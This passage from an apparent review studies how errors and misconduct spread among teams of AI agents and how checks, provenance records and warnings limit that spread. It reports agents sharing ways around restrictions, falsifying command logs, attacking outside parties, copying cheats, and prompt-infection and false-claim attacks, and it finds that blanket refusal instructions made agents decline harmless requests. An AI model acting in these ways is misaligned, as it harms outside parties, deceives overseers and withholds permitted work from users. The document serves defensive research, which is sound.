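The shared board also makes the incident hard to describe with a reproduction number. A post could reach every reader without any of them repeating it, so the rise from 20% to 90% might reflect one message with hundreds of readers. In some longer chains, a coordinator assigned work to an agent that then recruited others, but the overall participation figures don't show how many agents joined this way.

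### Other incidents

In another case involving OpenAI's agents, the shared board was a public website called DSEWiki. Wu and colleagues describe a reconstruction from the wiki's revision history, which found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. Without transcripts from the agents that read the posts, we can't tell how many acted on them. Wu and colleagues also note that agents could have found a shared board through common task inputs or information already on the web, without a message from another agent.

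In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. By Anderson's account, the model attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The agents thus reused one another's resources, but Anderson thinks that here, too, they may already have been misbehaving when they found one another.

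Anderson also discusses a 2025 case in which a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs for several Claude agents. The agents contributed to the harm, but the attackers divided the work themselves, so the case is not evidence that one agent's misconduct spread to others.

There is less evidence that self-copying messages spread outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear success among the attempts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. A self-copying message has to persuade each reader to repeat it, and the readers often have unrelated goals. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the posts stayed on OpenAI's board, and many offered help with something the readers already wanted. For now, the best evidence of harmful spread outside experiments involves useful methods posted in a shared place, rather than ideas that agents carry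 from one conversation to the next.

### Logs that could show cause

To show that one agent's output caused another's act, an investigator first has to establish who wrote the message and who read it. A list of posts does not show who read them. Wijk and colleagues matched posts to transcripts and, in a random sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. Names on the board were a less reliable way to identify authors. One agent accidentally impersonated another, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

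Investigators must also be able to tell from the log that an agent read the material before acting on it. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In their tests the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could make a copy appear to come before the original discovery.

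Agents should not be able to alter these records. The falsified commands the investigators found were small tests, but an agent could use the same technique to hide what it had done. Resets had also erased parts of many transcripts. One agent saw messages on the board that it had written but no longer remembered.

An investigator would also need transcripts from agents that never saw the board, ideally with the same model, task and time limit. If those agents attacked outside companies about as often as the board's members did, the board would explain little of the behavior. Even if they attacked much less often, the board might not account for the whole difference, because agents that look for a board may differ from those that don't.

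Replaying an agent's run would test more directly whether a post led it to attack. The investigator would restore the agent to its state just before it read the post, then run it many times with the post, without it, and with an unrelated post of the same length. The difference in how often the agent attacked would measure the post's effect on that agent. This requires a saved copy of the agent's full context and workspace, an isolated simulation of the outside services, and access to the original model. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

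## Does checking by other agents stop an error, and do different models help?

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents believed in a strict grader that didn't exist, but their agreement was weak evidence because most of them ran the same model and read the same message board. When a reviewer is added to a team of agents, its agreement can be weak evidence for the same reason. The reviewer is useful only if it is likely to notice errors that the author missed.

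### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the checker has not read the author's justification, uses evidence that the author didn't supply, and doesn't share the author's blind spots. The shopkeeper's reviewer had read the plan and looked nothing up. If it also ran the same model as the planner, its training data were equally out of date, and it met none of these conditions.

Reading a justification for faulty work can be enough to make a checking agent accept it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, describe agents that noticed a bug in a short program but accepted the same code when it included a false comment that the bug had been fixed. The false comment worked on all six systems they studied.

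A checker without separate evidence can only test whether a claim is consistent. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain had no company filings, so it let false figures through. Agents must also use the evidence they have. In one test by Anthropic, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

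Groups can also fail to use evidence that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong option and private facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%.

Blind spots are harder to remove, because a fresh context doesn't change the model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the errors that models reported when they reviewed the same material. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, and two sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. Giving the same model a different context and withholding the original request left the overlap at 60%. The overlap between different models may be lower partly because some models report more errors than others.

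A checker can help even if it uses the same model as the agent whose work it checks. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source or redo a calculation. If several attempts at a task disagree, it can investigate the disagreement. But an error can survive if all the attempts contain it and the checker never questions it.

### Challengers and inspectors

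Huang and colleagues tested what happens when one member of a team keeps making mistakes. Their systems ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models. In some runs they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, and in others they inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in teams of equals and 5.5% in hierarchies.

The structure may not explain this ranking. Only two systems represented each structure, and the faulty agent had a different job in each. In the chains, it was the only agent writing code, while in one of the hierarchies it was one of two debaters whose answers a judge compared. Having a second answer to compare could matter more than having a hierarchy. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer.

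A hierarchy also offers little protection when the faulty agent is at the top. In two of the systems, a faulty agent that assigned work did more damage than one that carried it out. Xie and colleagues later found likewise that faults in hubs did more damage than faults in workers.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. A "challenger" is an ordinary agent with an added instruction to question the messages it receives. An "inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a three-agent chain solved.

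| Defence | No planted errors | Faulty instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challengers | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the defences recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from altered messages. They probably worked so well because the experimenters planted errors in code that the agents could usually write correctly, so the checkers knew enough to spot them. When an agent makes a mistake unprompted, another copy of the same model is more likely to miss it. The checkers could also reason from the programming problem itself. A reviewer had no similar basis for judging Xie and colleagues' false notice that a data source had moved, and adding one was an unreliable defence.

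Groups can sometimes withstand a saboteur without any special defence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents rank survival equipment by importance, and told one team member to push for the worst possible answer. The teams' rankings hardly got worse. The agents tended to compromise, which reduced the saboteur's influence.

An error may spread even after a checker correctly rejects it, since agents sometimes copied cheats that Vaid's reviewer had rejected.

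### What "17 times" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and agent setup. They report that "independent" teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

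"Independent" here means that the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so these teams had no verification.

The amplification figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that a team failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53% of them. The table compares amplification with the average share of tasks that each kind of team failed.

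| System | Amplification in the logs | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined | 17.2 | 63% | 1.18 | 58% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 52% | 0.98 | 263% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 54% | 1.01 | 285% |
| Coordinator plus messages between workers | 5.1 | 55% | 1.03 | 515% |

The paper puts the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than its average success rates imply. On either measure, teams with a coordinator did better than teams that joined outputs without checking them, but on average no kind of team did much better than one agent. Amplification did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included the systems' other features.

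The averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, the coordinated teams succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 57% for single agents.

### How much several opinions are worth

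Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) = 0.33 + 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.94.

With nine agents it rises to 98%. These gains depend on the agents making different mistakes.

Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. Averaging n independent judgments divides their variance (a measure of random scatter) by n. If the judgments are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one judgment. The group is therefore worth

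n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8. Adding more voters brings this figure closer to 1/r, which here is 2, but never above it.

This formula measures the noise in an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose the five agents all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half. The correlation is then 0.5, and the majority is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94% = 87% of the time. Nine agents would be right 89% of the time, and no number of agents could exceed 90%.

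Copies of one model can give different answers because their output is partly random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated this randomness from the model's typical error on rough numerical estimates. The random deviations of two copies were almost uncorrelated, so a team could cancel them out by averaging its answers, but the typical error remained because every copy shared it.

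### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

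Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones may therefore reduce errors, but the two models will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

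When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about.

Correlations on other tasks are similar or higher. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table also includes the typical errors of 15 small models on numerical estimates.

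| Study | Task | Average correlation | Most independent votes any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | Judging whether a statement follows | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimating quantities | 0.64–0.67 | 1.5–1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those figures come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

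Choosing models from different families helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. For the numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

Agents also make correlated choices on tasks with no answer key. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, Anthropic reports that several agents in separate runs of a fiction workshop with no set subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

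Such choices can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue started programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ, but still much less than people would.

### Choosing a different checker

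Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a checker misses 40% of its errors. Then 4% of all answers contain an uncaught error. A second checker that independently misses 40% of errors would reduce this to 1.6%, but one that misses the same errors as the first would leave it at 4%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model or a related one. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own answers tended to be more similar to those of the model being checked. Strong reasoning models gained most from a checker in another model family.

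Checkers can also overstate how accurate other models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the rest. Each of these models overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from its own company.

A different model also has to be good enough at checking to find the mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three, marked most steps as correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so the cause may have been that those errors were harder to find, rather than Gemini being worse at checking its own work.

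### Teams that mix models

A weaker member can lower a team's accuracy even if its mistakes are independent. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 87% of the time, because the weaker voters overrule the stronger one's right answers more often than its wrong ones.

Discussion can add to this loss. The table shows the accuracy of three groups tested by Wynn and colleagues, first in a vote on the agents' original answers and then after debate.

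| Group | Common sense | Exams | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one weaker Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Two Llama, one stronger GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral lowered the accuracy of the first vote by 5 to 10 points. Debate then lowered it by another 7 to 8, even though the Llama agents outnumbered the weaker Mistral agent. Replacing one Llama agent with GPT-4o-mini instead raised the first vote's accuracy on all three tasks, and debate raised it further on exams and maths. But GPT-4o-mini alone was more accurate than this mixed group on every task.

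Studies with more models also suggest that the strength of a team's members matters more than their variety. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small open models. Three-model teams of strong models averaged 93.7%, those of weak models averaged 75.6%, and mixtures fell in between. Debate in these teams scored 1.0 point lower than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models.

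The one clear benefit of mixing models came on knowledge questions, where some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. But in those cases the vote gained 16.4 points over the best member and debate gained only 13.5, so the improvement came from pooling answers, not from discussing them.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make copies of one model differ by giving them personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. The personas generally lowered accuracy. Teams with nearly identical personas did worst, losing 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks. Giving agents different job titles may therefore be a poor substitute for using different models.

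Pappu and colleagues tested larger models by having teams of four different OpenAI and Anthropic models discuss questions from five difficult tests. On four tests, the teams scored only 0.5 to 2 points below their best single member, a gap that chance could explain with 100 questions. On the fifth, a maths test, they scored 10.5 points below. The paper's reported shortfalls of 6% to 41% look more discouraging because they compare the teams with an ideal team that answers correctly whenever any member can.

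When the team was told which member was most expert on each question, it beat its best single member on four of the five tests, though a real team would rarely have that information. In the ranking tasks, teams did much worse than an expert member even when they knew who the expert was. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and larger teams did worse. Compromising protected these teams from a saboteur, but it also kept them from making full use of an expert.

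Some mixed teams do better than this. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents worked on long tasks and exchanged findings through a shared hub. Adding different models raised the weaker agents' scores by more than ten points and the strongest agent's by a few points. Agents may benefit more from reading one another's findings than from having to agree on an answer.

How a mixed team is organized may also matter. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Compared with teams made up only of the strong model, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower, and those whose members debated scored 2.0 points higher. In most other comparisons, mixed teams have at best matched the strongest option. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed debates only occasionally beat the best same-model team, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams did worse than the best same-model team in six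 of eight cases.

A designer should therefore compare any mixed team with its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

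A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects invalid syntax however confidently an agent presents the code, so it can catch errors that a language model might miss. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, syntax errors had little effect on a system that ran its code. Errors of meaning, which don't stop a program from running, generally did more damage.

Tests can catch some of those errors, but only if they test for the right thing. The shopkeeper's tests checked the totals but not the package version, and Vaid's faulty test rejected every honest solution. Similarly, proof checkers confirm that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules, but a person or model still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original question.

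*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that a checker's blind spots leave a minimum level of undetected errors. A checker can have blind spots because it makes the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks, is much weaker than that agent, or approves everything. A mechanical checker that never errs would remove this minimum, but only for the property it checks.

Looking up a source is less mechanical, because the model still has to choose and interpret the source, but it can supply the missing evidence. The shopkeeper's reviewer would have learned from the package's official page that version 2 was out, whereas asking more copies of the planner's model would probably have produced the same outdated answer.

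Such a lookup also uses few tokens compared with another round of discussion. Running a test takes few tokens beyond those needed to read the result, although someone has to write the test first. REPA's targeted retrieval, which gave documents to a single agent, increased a workflow's token use by 16%. In Ferreira and colleagues' main comparison, which used copies of one model, debate took 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote among the same number of separate answers and was no more accurate.

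Adding judges to a panel soon brings little benefit. At the correlation Kohli measured, three judges are worth 1.7 independent votes, five are worth 2.0 and nine are worth 2.2. Tripling the panel from three judges to nine therefore adds only half a vote. Coordination also uses many tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that single agents achieved 3.1 times as much success per token as teams with a coordinator.

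The extra tokens can be worthwhile if agents divide up a large search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and review one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, but their instructions limited them to the core code. When only flaws in that code are counted, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

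## Do source records and warnings stop an error, and what do they cost?

In the shopkeeper's chain, the planner took "version 1 is the current release" from old training data. The plan didn't include that source, so the reviewer had no particular reason to look the version up. Checking every claim would have caught the mistake but used many tokens. Provenance is a record of where a claim came from, who passed it on and whether anyone checked it. It could help a reviewer choose what to check. Designers can instead tell agents to be more suspicious, but those agents may reject good messages along with bad ones.

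### How a guess comes to look like a fact

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through chains of five agents running small models. They chose claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to turn the previous agent's text into a "concise verified summary" for the next agent, although it had no way to verify anything.

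When all five agents ran the same model, 63% of the final versions kept the claim's original meaning. In a chain of five different models, 31% did, and on average 59% of the statements in the final versions were unsupported additions. The models in the mixed chain always ran in the same order, and more than half of the loss occurred at Mistral 7B's step, so mixing models may not be the cause.

The researchers then gave each agent a structured record containing the claim, its source, any evidence, its history and whether it had support. With these records, the claim kept its meaning in 97% of final versions from the same-model chains and 96% from the mixed chain. Some of this gain may come from the format, since an agent that has to return the claim in a separate field may just copy it. The records don't verify or block anything, so an unsupported claim can also arrive unchanged. The study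 didn't test whether the records made the last agent rely less on the claim.

Agents can also damage the records. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned a complete record in only 64.6% of its outputs. Software that stores the records outside the agents' messages would avoid this problem.

### Several reports from one source

Repeating a claim can make it look better supported than it is. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models news reports about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

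| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but seems to have discounted the copies too much. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and none after three copies with the note, although three copies should count for about as much as one report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims too.

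Agents usually reword what they pass on, which makes copies harder to discount. When the three reports differed in wording, Gemini Pro accepted every false claim, and it still accepted 36% when told in a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models can recognise two medical reports as coming from the same trial and still count them as independent confirmation.

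A safer method is to remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on the type of attack. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread through exact copies and 34% of those spread through rewrites with invented details. The filter also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

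Copies are hard to find. A detector based on shared text linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can always identify copies from the reports alone. Two agents that read the same document can write exactly the same reports as two agents that made separate observations, although separate observations deserve more confidence. In one of Bara's experiments, a method that groups similar reports changed its estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 when only the wording changed, but by 0.04 when the true number of sources quadrupled.

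Treating reports from a shared source as independent leads to overconfidence. Bara combined agents' reports this way and calculated a range that should contain the true value. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32 reports from the same source, because the extra reports narrowed the range without making it more accurate.

Telling agents to count each source only once can discard information, for example when two agents read the same accounts and notice different things. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

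| Correlation between errors in the three reports | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting the source once is exactly right only when the reports are perfect copies. When the reports' errors were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count the source once in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports were copies and worsened them when the errors were uncorrelated. A useful record would therefore show which source an agent used and whether the agent copied it, summarised it or examined it afresh.

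### Screening each claim before it is passed on

Xie and colleagues built a defence that keeps such records and also acts on them. Their software intercepts each message between agents and handles it in four steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims.
2. A small model compares each claim with a "lineage graph", which records earlier claims, their sources and how they depend on one another. A claim passes if it follows from confirmed claims and is blocked if it contradicts them. Otherwise the software holds it.
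3. What happens to held claims depends on the budget. "Speed" mode forwards them with a label marking them as uncertain. "Balanced" mode verifies those from influential agents, such as hubs and summarisers. "Strict" mode verifies them all, using GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base.
4. If any claim is blocked, the whole message goes back to its author with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the software drops the claims it still rejects and forwards unresolved ones with a warning. Unresolved claims never count as confirmed.

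In the shopkeeper's chain, nothing in the request supports or contradicts the claim that version 1 is current. Speed mode would label the claim as uncertain, which might prompt the reviewer to look it up. Strict mode would try to verify the claim and would catch the mistake if its knowledge base listed version 2.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on one chain, one star and one mesh framework. They planted false claims that were worded plainly or presented as either company policy or an urgent security warning. They compared the defence with agents that reviewed their own messages, a filter that replaced whole messages it classified as unsafe, and a guard that checked only whether messages followed permitted routes.

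| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Usable results free of the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
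| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The paper's headline figure, that the defence prevented infection in at least 89% of runs, is the average for Speed mode. A third of those runs used plainly worded claims, which rarely did much damage even without a defence. For the other two kinds of claim, Speed mode prevented infection in 86% of runs on average, compared with 6% for self-review. Speed mode's lowest result was 58%, in LangGraph against claims presented as company policy.

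The message filter and the route guard kept out most of the false claims, but they usually stopped the agents from finishing the job. The token figures leave out failed runs, so they understate the tokens needed for each usable result. If a failed run uses as many tokens as a successful one, each usable result takes about 181,000 tokens with the filter, 83,000 with the route guard and 24,000 in Speed mode.

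In a related test without any defence, a run took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. Compared with that, Speed mode uses roughly three times as many tokens and Strict mode eight times as many, and runs take about four to five times as long. Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as Speed mode and produces about five more clean results in every hundred.

Most of the benefit depended on blocking rejected claims. When the researchers kept the detection steps but let those claims through, only 3% of results were free of the false claim. This fits Vaid's finding that agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected but left in the record.

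The defence mainly slows an error's spread rather than correcting the error. In Xie and colleagues' epidemic model, Speed mode lowered the chance of passing on the claim in LangGraph from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate was zero, so by the model's threshold the error could still spread. It might reach more agents in a longer job.

### When the software confirms a falsehood

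The models that split, compare and verify claims can all make mistakes. Xie and colleagues tested the comparison step on claims that people had labelled. The small model wrongly passed 2.3% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o-mini 20.5%. The published percentages fit a sample of just 52 claims, so the small model's true rate could be several times higher. GPT-4o-mini also verifies the held claims, although it can consult the knowledge base when it does so.

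A wrongly confirmed claim could do more harm than an unchecked one. Suppose the verifier confirms that version 1 of the package is current. Later messages that repeat the claim then pass unchecked. If the reviewer looks up the package and writes that version 2 is out, the software sends the correction back because it contradicts a confirmed claim. At an error rate of 2.3%, a job with 100 unsupported claims has a 90% chance of confirming at least one of them. Such a system needs a way to reopen confirmed claims when new evidence arrives.

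Checking claims one at a time can also miss a false conclusion that agents draw from true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that read a shared feed. More than half of the decisions ended in accepting a rumour, whether the agents took a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added. If someone later disproves a premise, this record would also show which conclusions need correction.

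### Labels and signatures

A simpler source record is a label with the sender's name. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put the sending agent's name before each message so that the next agent would not treat it as a user's instruction. Used alone, the label lowered the success rate of their self-copying attack by only 5%. This may be because models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label, as Ye and colleagues found.

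Labels worked much better when combined with other safeguards. The attack succeeded 16% of the time when the system also repeated the user's instructions around agents' messages. This fell to 3% when agents were instead told never to modify the user's instructions, and to zero when a special symbol marked the text from other agents. The last combination may not keep stopping every attack. The symbol alone also did so at first, but 76% of attacks succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted their message to it. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and they wrote their attacks by hand, so the combinations could be weaker against automatically generated ones.

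An attacker can also forge a label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing authenticates the source. A cryptographic signature prevents this kind of forgery, but it proves only who sent the message, so a deceptive agent can still sign a false one.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which messages carry evidence for their claims. A separate service records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't edit. If the agent writes that the tests passed, it must attach the matching record, and the receiver's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. An agent's own report never counts as proof. This would help in cases like the Hugging Face incident, where some of OpenAI's agents falsified the recorded output of their own commands.

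Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. Receivers using plain A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712, because A2A cannot check such claims. With Ghosh's protocol, they accepted 10 as proven and another 76 flagged as unproven. In all 10, the evidence was out of date. For example, the code had passed its tests, but it had since changed and now failed them.

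Checking a message took about a millisecond, so most of the effort goes into setting up the logging service and routing important actions through it. The receiver also has to trust that service completely. The protocol covers only recorded events, such as a test run or a human approval. It could prove that the shopkeeper's reviewer had opened the package's official page, but not that the reviewer had understood it.

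*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey published before Ghosh's paper, found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls without demonstrating that the records are safe from tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested a complete chain of provenance.

### The cost of general suspicion

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested two ways to make agents wary of attacks in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent an instruction that would cause an explosion if it spread to the agent controlling the laboratory's robot. One defence was a general instruction to watch for such attacks. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different attack. Each defence had a version in which the agent only refused and another in which it also warned the other agents.

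The researchers separately asked agents to carry out unusual but harmless requests. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models, all now old.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to refuse and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
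| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the system safer but much less cooperative. In the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they stopped every attack, but agents accepted only 26% of harmless requests with one instruction and 17% with the other, down from 92%. The false memories had no measurable effect on cooperation. This may be because an example gives the agent a clearer idea of what an attack looks like, whereas a general instruction to be alert can apply to anything unexpected.

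Whether an instruction is worth giving depends on how common attacks are. Suppose agents receive one attack for every 100 unusual but harmless requests. The instruction to refuse prevents about one explosion in every ten attacks, but it also leads agents to turn down 35 more of every 100 harmless requests. They would turn down about 330 harmless requests for each explosion they prevented. That could be worthwhile in a chemistry laboratory but not in an office.

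It is uncertain how much the defenses reduce agents' willingness to accept harmless requests, because the researchers tested only six, all of them odd. Agents might have accepted routine requests as readily as before. Not every false memory helped every model. A memory of simply refusing left the share of GPT-4o-mini runs without an explosion at 50%, while a memory of also warning others raised it to 86%.

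More specific warnings may work better. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to agents' instructions that described one feature of the attack, a request to pass the message on. In Vaid's experiments, honest agents' early warnings named the faulty test. But to know the drawbacks of such warnings, researchers would have to measure how often agents also refuse legitimate requests, as Peigné and colleagues did.

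### One liar and one lone witness

Two of Anthropic's tests call for opposite responses to a single source that contradicts the others. In the test with four scouts, the agent had to stop believing the one that sometimes lied. Anthropic compared the agents with two policies, trusting every scout and excluding a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

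In the other test, each decisive fact was known to only one member of the group. This design, called a "hidden profile", comes from research on human groups. Only groups running Claude Mythos 5 usually chose the right option.

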